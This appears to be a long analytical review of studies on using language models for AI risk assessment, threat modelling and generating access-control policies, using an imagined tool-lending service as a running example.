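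The labelling is a bigger problem, because a program labelled the news harms and people labelled the models' answers. The categories also overlap. Deepfakes were a prominent subject under societal impacts, so a person might have put GPT-4's sentence about fake videos there, while the program put a similar sentence from the news under AI-generated content. So GPT-4 may have mentioned harms from AI-generated content after all.

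One way to avoid this problem is to compare only the answers that people labelled. Governance harms make up 70 of the 906 valid answers from the fine-tuned models (7.7%) and 4 of the 1,028 from the instruction-following models (0.4%). Economic harms make up 11% and 29% respectively, so both differences remain. The counts for AI-generated content are 9 and 0. This difference is in the same direction as before but depends on a handful of borderline decisions. The evidence that GPT-4 misses harms about autonomous systems looks stronger here than in the comparison with the news, because the fine-tuned models wrote 24 such harms. But Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote four, so the gap is not common to instruction-following models. The excess of privacy harms is also specific to GPT-4.

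The request for a single harm matters most for a deployer, who would normally ask for a list. This request could explain the excess of economic harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined a later news sample from 27 countries and found economic risks in about 25% of the articles that reported harms. Those articles averaged nearly three harms each. If a model named the economic harm whenever one applied, about 25% of its answers would be economic, close to GPT-4's 24.5%, even if it could have listed the other harms too.

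Governance could also appear lower on a longer list. When Allaham and Diakopoulos asked GPT-4 for five harms of their own technology, one answer was that communities might see decisions influenced by AI as less transparent or accountable. That is close to the governance category, but the technology was itself a governance tool, so the subject was obvious. There is strong evidence that GPT-4 almost never names governance first, but the study does not show whether it would leave governance out of a list of twenty harms.

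GPT-3.5 extracted the baseline, and the researchers checked its summaries on only 20 articles, so the measured gap could be too small or too large. If GPT-3.5 missed complaints about governance, the true gap is larger. If it recorded calls for regulation as harms, the true gap may be smaller. A lack of rules is arguably a condition that allows harm rather than a harm itself, so a model asked for a negative impact of a technology, based on a description of its features, could reasonably name something else. Deployers would still want the lack of rules in their risk assessment, so they may have to ask for it.

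The fine-tuned models had an easier task than the table suggests. The researchers split the data by pair, and articles averaged about two harms each, so many test descriptions had probably also appeared in training with a different harm. A model trained on harms from the news also ought to produce harms that resemble the news. Its wider range shows that even a small model can learn which harms the press prioritizes, which is useful but is not the same as foreseeing harms better. A follow-up from November 2024, *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies*, again found that a fine-tuned Mistral-7B covered categories in which GPT-4 had gaps. The follow-up adds little independent support because it comes from the same research group and uses the same approach.

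### What the news leaves out

News coverage has an advantage as a baseline because the companies selling AI do not write it. In their 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues hand-labelled 1,060 harms from the news using a taxonomy built from 8 government policies and 16 company policies. They had to add 16 categories, including overreliance, mental and emotional harm, and AI governance. The policies, which people wrote, had therefore also missed governance as a category, so GPT-4's neglect of it is not unique to language models.

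News coverage of AI harms also varies by country and political leaning. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared coverage in six countries. Socioeconomic and environmental risks appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles that reported harms and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Right-leaning US outlets covered discrimination and toxic content more often than left-leaning ones (36.1% against 24.9%), and some of their examples concerned bias against conservatives. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had found, partly because of paywalls. A different choice of outlets would give different percentages, so a deployer can use the categories as a list of subjects to consider but should not treat the percentages as targets.

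The main gap in news coverage is harms that build up slowly. In the six-country study, the least covered risks were overreliance on AI and loss of human control over decisions, which appeared in 9.3% of articles. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024) noted that their news categories did not include alienation or loss of agency, which researchers have described at length. Incident databases, which draw heavily on news reports, have the same gap, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026).

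A model can list harms of this kind if the prompt names the areas to consider. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini descriptions of 2,078 job tasks and asked for up to five risks of using an AI agent for each. Their prompt told the model to consider the technology, the people working with it and the wider organisation or society. Of the resulting scenarios, 21.3% concerned workers gradually losing their skills or their ability to oversee the agent. Workers who reviewed a sample of scenarios from their own occupations gave them an average plausibility rating of 4.03 out of 5. If the model's list were scored against harms reported in the news, these risks would add little to its score.

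### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 comparison with models from 2025 or 2026, and the more recent experiments were designed to answer different questions, so it is unknown whether the gaps persist. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) still says that models default to generic concerns such as privacy or bias, but cites earlier work for this.

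Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops in which teams listed the effects of an AI product with or without a model's help. The help improved assessments of a companion chatbot but did little to improve those of a system that allocates kidneys to transplant patients. They suggest that current models may be of limited use where deep expertise matters. A gap between the harms models foresee and those reported in the news could therefore close for familiar products but remain for specialised ones.

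The closest recent test measured whether a model recognises a risk that someone else has named. In *LITMUS*, Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) took 200 cases from a database of AI incidents and rewrote each as a description of a product that had not yet caused harm. They then asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, whether the risk behind the incident applied. The model classified the risk as applicable in 199 cases. It also did so in 32 of 120 pairs in which the risk was meant to be irrelevant, such as unfair discrimination by a system that changes lanes when its sensors report a safe distance. When the researchers reworded the statement to say that the risk did not apply, the model still classified the risk as applicable in 55 of the 120 pairs.

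These results suggest that a deployer could fill some gaps by asking a model about each of the ten news categories in turn. The model would probably recognise a governance problem that it had not raised unprompted. It would also accept many risks that do not apply, and someone would have to remove them. Tirupathi and colleagues built a system that searches for published evidence for and against each risk. With the reworded statements, it wrongly accepted only 11 of the 120 irrelevant risks, but it rejected 23 of the 200 real ones. One of the rejected real risks came from Zillow, a property company that closed its home-buying business after its price predictions proved inaccurate. The search had found research on highly accurate house-price models, which the system treated as evidence against the risk.

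## Risks of a companion chatbot listed by practitioners, by models and by users

In the news comparison, GPT-4 read a product description and named one harm. Researchers have also tried more elaborate ways of asking models about risks. For one product, a chatbot that offers companionship and emotional support, they compared the risks listed by practitioners with those listed by models, then gave users both kinds of list.

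### Asking one model for harms

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that pairs each group of people a system affects with each kind of error it can make. For a system that screens job applications, the people include the applicant, the applicant's family and the hiring manager, and the errors include rejecting a good candidate. The tool writes an unfinished story for each pair. For example, "you" are the applicant, the system has wrongly rejected you, and the reader must fill in why this may harm you. GPT-3 completed every story three times, and so did crowd workers.

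The crowd and GPT-3 found about the same number of kinds of harm, but different kinds. In a scenario about content moderation, the crowd averaged 13.9 kinds for each affected group, GPT-3 averaged 12.9, and the two together reached 18.5. GPT-3 wrote more about poor service and lost opportunities, and the crowd wrote more about legal trouble, damaged reputations and stereotypes. Some of the combined gain comes from having six answers to each story instead of three, and the experiment did not test six answers from a single source. The difference in kinds is better established, since it was statistically significant in four of the five scenarios.

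*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) puts a similar generator inside the software that people use to write prompts. It shows news reports of related incidents and an editable tree of possible uses, people affected and harms. The researchers tested it on 42 people at Google, who listed the harms of an email summariser unaided, practised on another product with help, and then listed the harms of an article summariser unaided. Those who had practised with Farsight listed 2.4 more harms on average the second time, while those who had used a written guide listed slightly fewer. The average likelihood and severity of the harms did not change noticeably, but the seven raters agreed only slightly more than they would by chance (weighted kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity).

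*ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that first lists possible uses of a technology, then classifies the risk of each use under the EU's AI Act. In a test on facial recognition, 25 practitioners rated 94.5% of the classifications as accurate.

Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, criticize all three tools for using the model as a single expert, and say they therefore tend to return risks that are plausible and severe but often generic. The earlier papers only partly support this. Nobody rated the novelty of the harms Farsight generated. Many of the uses ExploreGen listed were new to the practitioners who tried it, and all nine professionals who reviewed AHA!'s output pointed to sensible harms they thought they would have missed. Some of the nine worried more about volume, because someone would have to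 sort through the hundreds of harms such a tool produces.

Another remedy for generic answers is to supply the language model with risks that people have already recorded. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, collected 450,000 model cards, the documents that developers publish to describe their models. Only 14% mentioned risks, and in 96% of those the text was copied from another card. That left 2,672 distinct cards, to which the researchers added 649 real incidents. Given a model's description, their tool finds similar cards and incidents, then uses GPT-4o to adapt the risks to that model.

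When the tool drew on the ten most similar model cards, it recovered about 75% of the risks on popular developers' cards, but only about 20% of the risks it retrieved matched any on the card. The researchers read the unmatched risks for the ten most downloaded models and judged most of them relevant. For example, the card for one of Google's text models listed biased training data and harmful content but not misinformation or malicious use. Some of the other unmatched risks were near-duplicates or belonged to a similar model.

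### A network of simulated stakeholders

Zhou and colleagues changed who the model pretends to be. Their method has three steps.

The program first finds stakeholders by referral. It starts with five roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, end user and regulator. A language model plays each role and names others who influence the product or are affected by it. The program merges near-duplicates and repeats the process with the new roles until no more appear or it reaches a set number of rounds. For the companion chatbot, this added parents, mental health researchers and clinical pharmacists, among others.

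The second step links each role to the roles it recommended. The program then removes some links to leave a small-world network, which has tightly linked groups and a few links between them, so a short chain connects any two roles. The links run one way and never form a loop. In each round, a role receives the risks written by the roles that link to it and then writes its own.

The last step ranks the risks by the position of whoever raised them. The most successful ranking for novelty used betweenness centrality, which measures how often a member lies on the shortest path between two others. For example, Shedlend's network might have seven roles, with the direction of the links ignored. The developer, designer and lawyer all know one another, as do the borrower, the lender and the lender's housemate. A repairer who services returned tools knows only the designer and the lender. The repairer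 lies between 9 pairs of roles, because any message from one group to the other must go through the repairer. The designer and the lender each lie between 8 pairs, and the other four roles between none. Betweenness therefore ranks the repairer first, whereas a count of contacts would rank the designer and the lender first, with three each.

The reasoning behind this is that a person between two groups sees problems that neither group sees alone. The repairer might know that borrowers remove the guard from a saw, while the chatbot's instructions assume that it is in place. A risk's score adds up the positions of everyone who raised it:

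score of a risk = sum of the betweenness of each role that raised it

Agreement still counts toward a risk's score. For example, a risk that only the repairer raises scores 9, while one that both the designer and the lender raise scores 16.

Zhou and colleagues compared versions of this method with a single model prompted as an expert and with Plurals, an existing system in which several simulated people discuss a question without this kind of network. The table gives average scores on a five-point scale. "Overall quality" is the average of plausibility, likelihood, severity, usability and specificity to the product. All four network versions rank risks by betweenness.

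| Method | Novelty | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 2.32 | 3.29 |
| Plurals | 2.98 | 3.72 |
| Small-world network, 5 fixed roles | 2.36 | 3.19 |
| Small-world network, 30 fixed roles | 3.12 | 3.73 |
| Random network, roles found by referral | 3.22 | 3.78 |
| Small-world network, roles found by referral | 3.48 | 3.99 |

The full method scored about 1.1 points higher on novelty than the single model and 0.5 higher than Plurals. The network explains little of this. With only the five starting roles, the small-world version barely beat the single model. Adding referrals raised its score by 1.12, while replacing random links with small-world ones added 0.26. Ranking by betweenness instead of by number of contacts added another 0.30 but slightly lowered overall quality, from 4.05 to 3.99. A deployer who can't build such a system could probably get much of the benefit by finding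 more of the people a product affects and having the model answer as each of them. Listing them in one prompt may not be enough, since the single model's prompt also included a list of stakeholders.

### What the novelty scores measured

The scores came from five AI ethicists whom Zhou and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. The ethicists rated how creative and non-obvious each risk was on a scale from 1 to 3, and the researchers converted the ratings to a five-point scale. The gain of 1.1 points is therefore only about 0.6 or 0.7 of a point on the original scale, depending on the conversion.

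The choice of risks matters more, because the evaluation used only risks that both the practitioners and the models had listed. The baseline was a list of 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had produced in eight workshops. For each one, a program found the five most similar risks from the models, and the researchers checked by hand whether any of them had the same meaning. They found a match for 108. A model could not improve its novelty score by listing a risk that no practitioner had thought of, although the method was meant to find such risks. The scores show which methods favour the less obvious risks among those the practitioners also found.

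The highest-rated example fits this reading. An agent playing a parent generated the risk that a user could rely on the chatbot so heavily that real friendships suffer. This risk received a 5 for novelty, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had documented the harm, and the practitioners had listed a similar risk.

All the methods together covered 44% of the risks that practitioners listed. The other 56% had no match in any model's output, which is a large gap for a familiar product, even with dozens of simulated stakeholders. Limiting the search to five candidates for each risk could have hidden some matches, but probably not most of them.

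The practitioners' list may not be entirely human, either. It came from eight of the eleven workshops that Govers and colleagues held on the companion chatbot. Three of the six teams in their main experiment had an AI assistant, and some of the other five workshops, which were design workshops, tested an early version of it. At most seven of the eleven workshops were free of AI, so at least one of the eight probably involved a model. If some of the 244 risks came from a model, the 44% is too high.

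### Users who started from each list

The second evaluation avoids the problem with matching because it counts the consequences people think of after reading a list of risks. Zhou and colleagues recruited 40 young people, mostly from non-Western backgrounds and nearly all frequent chatbot users, and divided them into 11 teams. Five teams read a report with 20 of the practitioners' risks, and the other six read one with 20 risks from the small-world method. All of them then drew a Futures Wheel, a diagram with the product at the centre, its direct consequences in the first ring, and the consequences of those in two outer rings.

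Teams that started from the model-made list found an average of 21.1 risks, against 15.6 for the others. Both groups averaged 5.2 in the first ring, so the whole difference came from the outer rings (8.7 against 5.2 in the second and 7.2 against 5.2 in the third). The paper calls this a significant improvement but reports no statistical test, and with five teams in one group and six in the other, a couple of talkative teams could account for much of the gap.

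The paper is inconsistent about which kinds of risk increased. The abstract names systemic, human-computer interaction and environmental risks, while the introduction replaces "environmental" with "socioeconomic". The taxonomy the researchers used combines socioeconomic and environmental risks into one category, and "systemic" is not one of the categories they report.

| Category | Started from practitioners' list | Started from model-made list |
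|---|---|---|
| Human-computer interaction | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Privacy and security | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The largest increase was in failures of the system itself, which neither the abstract nor the introduction mentions. The figures also conflict with the paper's statement that privacy and security was the only category in which the practitioners' list led to more risks. Subtracting the four categories from the totals leaves 5.7 risks per team for those who started from the practitioners' list and 2.8 for the others. Either the practitioners' list also led to more risks in some other category, or the researchers calculated the category averages differently from the totals, so the increase in the total is more reliable than any claim about which categories it came from.

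The two starting lists differ in ways that could explain part of the pattern. The table paraphrases some of their items.

| Subject | Practitioners' 20 risks | Model-made 20 risks |
|---|---|---|
| A user in crisis | None | The chatbot might miss signs of danger |
| Medication | None | Users could misunderstand advice and take medicine wrongly |
| Dependence | Loneliness, one-sided attachment, alienation | Reliance on the chatbot in place of people, isolation |
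| Attackers | Hacks, data breaches, scams | None |
| Changes to the product | Users may feel harmed if the chatbot changes | None |
| Accountability and law | Unclear who is responsible, laws hard to write | Weak transparency or bias controls could cause legal problems |

Half of the risks listed by models are things the chatbot does badly, such as giving wrong health advice or crashing under heavy use. Teams that read about these failures found more system failures, and teams that read about hacks found more privacy and security risks. Buçinca and colleagues saw a similar effect in AHA!, where a story that mentioned financial strain drew more answers about money and opportunities. Users may have extended the lists they received.

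Wording may also matter. It is hard to imagine what happens next from "Possibilities of scams" or "Difficulties in legislating effectively", but easy when the risk is a person misreading medication advice. A fairer test would present both lists in the same style. The experiment also had no group that started from a single model's list, so it doesn't show whether the simulated network helps users more than an ordinary prompt would.

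Still, both samples had gaps. None of the 20 items sampled from the practitioners' top risks covered a user in crisis, which a companion chatbot's risk assessment should include. The model-made sample left out attackers and had little on accountability, which GPT-4 also rarely named in the comparison with the news. A deployer who treated either report as complete would have missed something serious, although these are only samples and the missing subjects may appear elsewhere in the full output.

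Users can also find gaps in the structure of an assessment tool. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) matches new products with past AI incidents by comparing eight features that the researchers chose, such as the technology, the industry and the main users. The researchers added 13 features, including vulnerable groups, existing safeguards and the applicable law, based on feedback from 21 people familiar with AI who had tried the tool. Shedlend's main users are adults with sheds, and the original features had no separate place to record that a few borrowers are teenagers.

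A model judge preferred the tool's recommendations to those of a generic baseline in 86.2% of pairs before the change and 91.4% after it. The researchers had revised the criteria for the later comparison in response to the same feedback, so the rise does not measure how much the 13 features helped.

### Teams with and without a model's help

In their main experiment, Govers and colleagues tested a more modest use of models, in which people write the list and can ask a model for help. The 54 participants formed six teams for the companion chatbot and four for the kidney-allocation system. Half the teams for each product had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which could offer hints, suggest or refine ideas, group similar ones and find real incidents. Five expert raters scored each idea. The table shows the results for risks only.

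| | Chatbot, no AI | Chatbot, with AI | Kidneys, no AI | Kidneys, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of risks | 80 | 96 | 42 | 46 |
| Plausibility (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.70 |
| Severity (1–5) | 3.30 | 3.56 | 3.53 | 3.51 |
| Specific to the product (1–3) | 1.87 | 1.89 | 1.75 | 1.96 |
| Novelty (1–3) | 1.80 | 1.83 | 1.70 | 1.80 |

In the paper, the chatbot teams with AI produced 48% more ideas than those without it, but that figure includes benefits and ways to reduce the risks. They listed 20% more risks, which were more plausible and more severe but no more novel. For kidney allocation, the only significant improvement in the risks was that they were more specific to the product. The chatbot comparison had three teams with AI and three without, and the kidney comparison had two of each, so differences between teams could account for some of these results.

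The lack of novelty is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' complaint about single models. Govers and colleagues also noticed that the risks people came up with themselves tended to be more systemic and longer-term, while the assistant mostly suggested ways the model could fail. The model-made list given to the young users also emphasized technical failures, so simulated stakeholders may have reduced this tendency without removing it.

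After the workshop, chatbot teams with an AI assistant rated their confidence in carrying out a risk assessment at 3.80 out of 5, compared with 3.03 for teams without one. Greater confidence is welcome if their list of risks is better, but it could also make a team stop looking for risks too early.

The professionals who reviewed AHA! disagreed about when to consult the model. Some wanted inexperienced teams to start from its list, while others wanted teams to think for themselves first and use it as a check. Workshop participants mostly took the second approach and turned to the assistant when they ran out of ideas or time. Fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from it. One participant noticed that consulting it late, under time pressure, made the team "less critical of what the tool said".

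## Threat models and access rules for software applications

A risk assessment for Shedlend might list the risk that strangers could learn where a lender lives. A threat model must also identify which page reveals the address, who could open that page and what check would stop them. A language model therefore needs a description of the software as well as the product to draft a threat model.

*Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company EPAM Systems, describes the parts of such a document. The table shows how the main parts apply to Shedlend.

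| Part | What it lists | Example from Shedlend |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | People and programs that use the system | Borrowers, lenders, administrators |
| Assets | Things that need protection | Home addresses, deposits |
| Entry points | Places where requests come in | The login page, the booking form, the chatbot |
| Trust boundaries | Places where data passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one | Between a borrower's phone and Shedlend's server |
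| Threats | What an attacker could do | A borrower changes the number in a web address and opens someone else's booking |
| Controls | What would stop the attacker | The server checks that the booking belongs to the person asking for it |

Security engineers usually start from an existing checklist or standard. STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) lists general security requirements for applications and criteria for verifying them.

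Language models are trained on a great deal of this general material. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues, 2025) tested five models and found that they recalled security facts and recognised known flaws well, but did much worse at judging a system's architecture or designing a secure system. The five were mostly small models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so stronger ones may do better. Still, the result suggests looking for gaps in whatever is particular to one application.

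### Recovering a hidden threat model

Grynets and colleagues took a threat model from a public library run by OWASP. It covers a browser isolation system, which opens web pages away from the user's computer. They gave their pipeline the description of the system, including its actors, components, data flows, trust boundaries and assumptions, but withheld the threat model's 11 threats and 6 risks. The pipeline wrote 12 threats and 12 risks, and the researchers matched the two lists by meaning.

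Besides strict and relaxed coverage, they calculated a weighted version that gives half credit for a partial match:

weighted coverage = (full matches + 0.5 × partial matches) ÷ (all baseline items)

| | Full matches | Partial matches | Missed | Strict | Weighted | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 threats | 5 | 6 | 0 | 45.5% | 72.7% | 100% |
| 6 risks | 4 | 2 | 0 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 100% |

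The pipeline missed no threat entirely, but it matched more than half of them only partially. Grynets and colleagues attribute this mainly to framing. For example, the experts listed an attacker taking over the control plane, which manages the rest of the system. The pipeline split this into separate problems such as privilege escalation, altered audit logs and a compromised login service. An engineer may find the separate items easier to fix, but a manager reading them might not realise that a single break-in could cause all of them.

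This result is much better than the one for the companion chatbot, where all the methods together matched only 44% of the practitioners' risks, but the task was easier. The system description came from the same library entry as the hidden threats, so someone had already done a large part of the work by identifying the trust boundaries and writing down the assumptions. The entry is also public and could have been in the model's training data. The researchers matched the items by hand and don't report checking whether other people would match them the same way. With only 11 threats, changing one verdict from partial to full would raise strict coverage by nine percentage points.

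### What a vague requirement costs

A partial match can matter a great deal when a coding agent must act on it. Grynets and colleagues cite the requirement that the system "must prevent unauthorized access", which leaves the agent to guess which access is unauthorized. Under their improved version, a regular user must not read, update or delete something another user owns unless an administrator role or an explicit grant of permission allows it. This specifies the actor, the resource, the forbidden operations and the exception, so a programmer can implement the rule and a tester can try to violate it.

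They then measured how such detail affected working software. A coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex wrote the server for a tennis court booking service from the same functional specification under three conditions: with no security requirements, with ASVS, and with a security model of the booking service. The researchers ran 221 tests that the agent had never seen. They repeated each condition three times, and the table gives the most common result.

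| Test category | Tests | Failures with no security requirements | Failures with ASVS | Failures with application-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business logic | 43 | 17 | 15 | 9 |
| Administrator safety | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Authorization | 30 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Input validation | 38 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Contract conformance | 34 | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| Ten other categories | 72 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 221 | 50 | 42 | 36 |

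Runs under the same condition differed by at most two failures, so the drop from 50 failures to 42 and 36 is unlikely to be due to chance. The contract conformance tests check whether responses follow the published format, which mostly concerns reliability. Without these tests, the totals are 37, 29 and 22.

ASVS helped with problems that most applications share, such as input validation. The application-specific model helped most with business logic, where the right behaviour depends on the service. No general standard includes the rules that a manager may change only the courts they manage, that nobody may demote the last administrator, or that a finished booking must stay closed. Shedlend would need similar rules, such as not letting a borrower mark a tool as returned before the lender has it back.

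The size of the gain is less certain for a deployer who lets a model write everything. The researchers' method has an expert review the security model before the coding agent uses it, so the experiment doesn't show how well an unreviewed draft would work. The same team prepared the security model and the tests, and may have had the same problems in mind for both. Even the best version failed 36 tests, so the detailed requirements don't replace testing.

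### Threat models written from source code

Many applications have no careful description for a model to start from. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Amazon Web Services that works instead from the repository, the folder that holds an application's source code and settings.

A scanner agent reads the repository and records its technologies, services, login methods and data flows. Another agent uses this record to describe threats in a fixed pattern, in which an actor with some kind of access can take an action that leads to an impact and a further consequence. For each threat, the system builds an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the root and the steps towards it on the branches. It matches the steps with techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and proposes a countermeasure for each technique. Ordinary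 programs check the format at every stage. Experts can correct the draft at three points, and at one of them the system prompts them to check for missing threats.

The results can be quite specific. For a chatbot application, one threat was that an insider with database permissions could read stored conversations, including personal details that the chatbot's filter had missed. The countermeasure limited each function of the application to particular database tables.

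Leo and colleagues ran the system on seven sample applications with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also gave the same model the whole job in a single conversation, without the separate stages. The quality scores run from 0 to 1 and come from a panel of model judges.

| | ThreatForest | Single conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of threats | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Quality of attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
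| Acceptable matches with ATT&CK | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Quality of countermeasures | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Attack steps per application | 240 | 87 |
| Cost per application | $7.78 | $1.33 |

The simpler method produced better threats and countermeasures for about a sixth of the price. ThreatForest produced nearly three times as many attack steps, and a deployer worried about gaps might reasonably pay more for that breadth. But the experiment had no expert-written threat model for any of the seven applications, so it doesn't show whether the additional steps include any that an expert would have listed.

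The number of threats is not a useful guide either. ThreatForest wrote exactly 12 for each of the seven applications, from the chatbot to a car manufacturing system, although they are unlikely to all face the same number. ThreatForest is designed to produce one attack tree per threat, but the chatbot got only 9 trees, which left at least three threats without one, and a meeting transcription service got 19. The most common defect was that threats mentioned components missing from the scanner's record of the application. An expert who knows the application well enough to notice such a threat can delete it quickly.

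### Translating a policy that people have written

In these experiments the model had to infer what an application needed. The task is easier when an organisation already has a written policy, because the model only has to turn the text into rules that a program can check. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) did this with parts of the EU's AI Act, an AI risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, the US health privacy rule HIPAA and Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard.

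The Policy→Tests pipeline splits a document into passages and selects those that seem to contain an obligation or a prohibition. A language model turns each into a record with separate fields, such as who must comply, what they must do and under which conditions. A second step looks for faults and repairs them, and another merges duplicates. For comparison, two people independently wrote rules from a sample of the passages, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements.

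According to the paper's abstract, the generated rules "closely match strong human baselines". This is a fair description of how well the pipeline found the relevant passages (F1 of 0.75 to 0.84, depending on the document), but not of the rules' content. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between the pipeline's fields and the human ones was only 0.24 to 0.30. In a separate comparison, GPT-5-mini found nearly all the passages (F1 of about 0.97), but its conditions scored 0.44 at best. Some of this difference is probably a matter of judgment, since the human annotators didn't always agree about the fields either.

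Coverage ranged from 0.55 for the AI Act to 0.76 for HIPAA. The AI Act figure and the F1 score of 0.79 for the same document can't both be right unless they refer to different sets of passages. If the pipeline found 55% of the passages and made no false selections, F1 would be only 0.71 (2 × 0.55 ÷ 1.55). Coverage may also be overstated for every document, because the annotators worked from passages that the pipeline had already selected and would not have seen any obligation that the selection step had missed.

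Datla and colleagues report that the pipeline often softens or drops qualifiers and blurs the difference between "may", "should" and "shall". It also has trouble when a condition appears in a different part of the document from the rule it modifies. Suppose Shedlend's policy says that lenders should reply to requests within two days, and a later section exempts lenders on holiday. A translation could easily turn this into a strict two-day deadline for every lender. The output format may contribute to the problem. The paper's text lists fields for conditions and exceptions, but the format in its appendix has neither and doesn't allow extra fields.

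Imperfect rules can still be useful. The researchers used three rules based on HIPAA to filter an AI assistant's answers, and the share that broke the rules fell from 34% to 5% across 60 prompts. The pipeline processed all four documents for about $20, while an experienced person needs five to eight minutes for each rule.

### Access rules that run but let the wrong people in

A dropped condition does more harm in an access rule, which specifies who may do what with which resource. Many companies write these rules in policy languages such as Rego and Cedar, and a program called a policy engine applies them automatically to every request.

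SecurityWeek's *Silent Drift* warns that generated access rules can look right and still grant the wrong access. The article is an interview with Vatsal Gupta, a security engineer at Apple, who describes five recurring errors: models omit conditions such as region or ownership, leave out the rule that denies access, invent attributes that the system doesn't have, drop time limits and approvals, or confuse one action with another. The article gives no figures and names no paper.

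Gupta's published research supports part of this list. An earlier paper, *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026), introduced a tool that translates sentences into Rego. Of 389 sentences the tool accepted, 371 produced rules that compiled, meaning the policy engine could read them. Of those rules, 98.9% passed tests in which they should refuse access and 82.2% passed tests in which they should grant it. These figures are weak evidence about missing conditions, because the tool derived the tests from the same interpretation of the sentence as the rule. If it missed the words "their own" in a sentence about patients' records, the tests would omit that condition too.

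In a later paper, *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy measured missing conditions and denials. They gave Claude 372 access requirements in plain English. With one simple prompt, it returned a usable rule for only 77. All 77 rules compiled, but many lacked something important. The table compares them with rules for the same requirements from an improved version of the tool, which also used Claude.

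| What the requirement contained | Requirements | Correct with one prompt | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prohibition | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| A limit to the user's own items | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| A limit to items with a certain status, such as "pending" | 9 | 5 | 9 |

On Shedlend, a missing ownership condition would turn "lenders may edit their own listings" into "lenders may edit listings", and any lender could change anyone's. A missing denial is less obvious. Suppose suspended members may not book tools, but the generated rule only refuses requests by default. On its own, this keeps suspended members out, but once someone adds a rule that members may book tools, suspended members can book them too, because nothing specifically excludes them. So the five failures on prohibitions are defects, but they may cause no harm until the company combines the rules with others.

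The samples are tiny, so the paper's percentages (37.5% for prohibitions, for instance) are very imprecise. The tool's perfect scores on ownership and status are also less impressive than they look, because the tool already checks for almost exactly what the evaluation measures. It searches the original sentence for phrases like "their own" and prompts the model to try again if the rule has no matching condition. A deployer could easily copy this check, but it only works for phrases that someone has thought to include.

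Gupta also warned about invented attributes, dropped time limits and confused actions. The experiment found no invented attributes with either method. It didn't measure the other two problems, so the interview is the only evidence for them.

*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) also reports subtle errors in generated policies, even when the prompt specifies the requirement precisely. In its example, developers should be able to read the files under "project-data/", but the model grants access to everything whose name begins with "project-", which could include a folder of project passwords. The paper notes that rules written by people can be hard to check too.

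### Inferring access rules from code

Often nobody has written the access requirements down in one place. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models infer these requirements for 228 applications from source code, comments and documentation. In a bookstore application, for instance, a correct policy needs information from all three sources. The documentation states that publishers may view their own books, the code shows that the "owner" field contains the publisher's username, and a comment adds that a publisher called Dante may also see one particular book that belongs to William.

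The developers' own policies might be wrong, so the researchers kept them out of the prompts and didn't use them as the main baseline. Instead, they had models from other companies generate test requests from the same evidence, each with an expected decision. People reviewed 390 of these tests and judged between 91.5% and 96.9% of them correct, depending on the policy language.

After automatic repairs, at least 99% of the generated policies were valid in all three languages. Their decisions were less reliable.

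| Policy language | Valid after repair | Decisions that matched the tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 100% | 98.2–99.6% |
| Cedar | 99.1–100% | 82.0–86.5% |
| Rego | 99.0–100% | 76.3–80.2% |

Mostofa and colleagues attribute the pattern to the number of conditions behind each decision. About 82% of the OpenFGA tests depended on at most one condition, while more than a third of the Cedar and Rego tests depended on six or more. Validity checks detect none of these wrong decisions, because a rule that omits one of its six conditions is still valid code.

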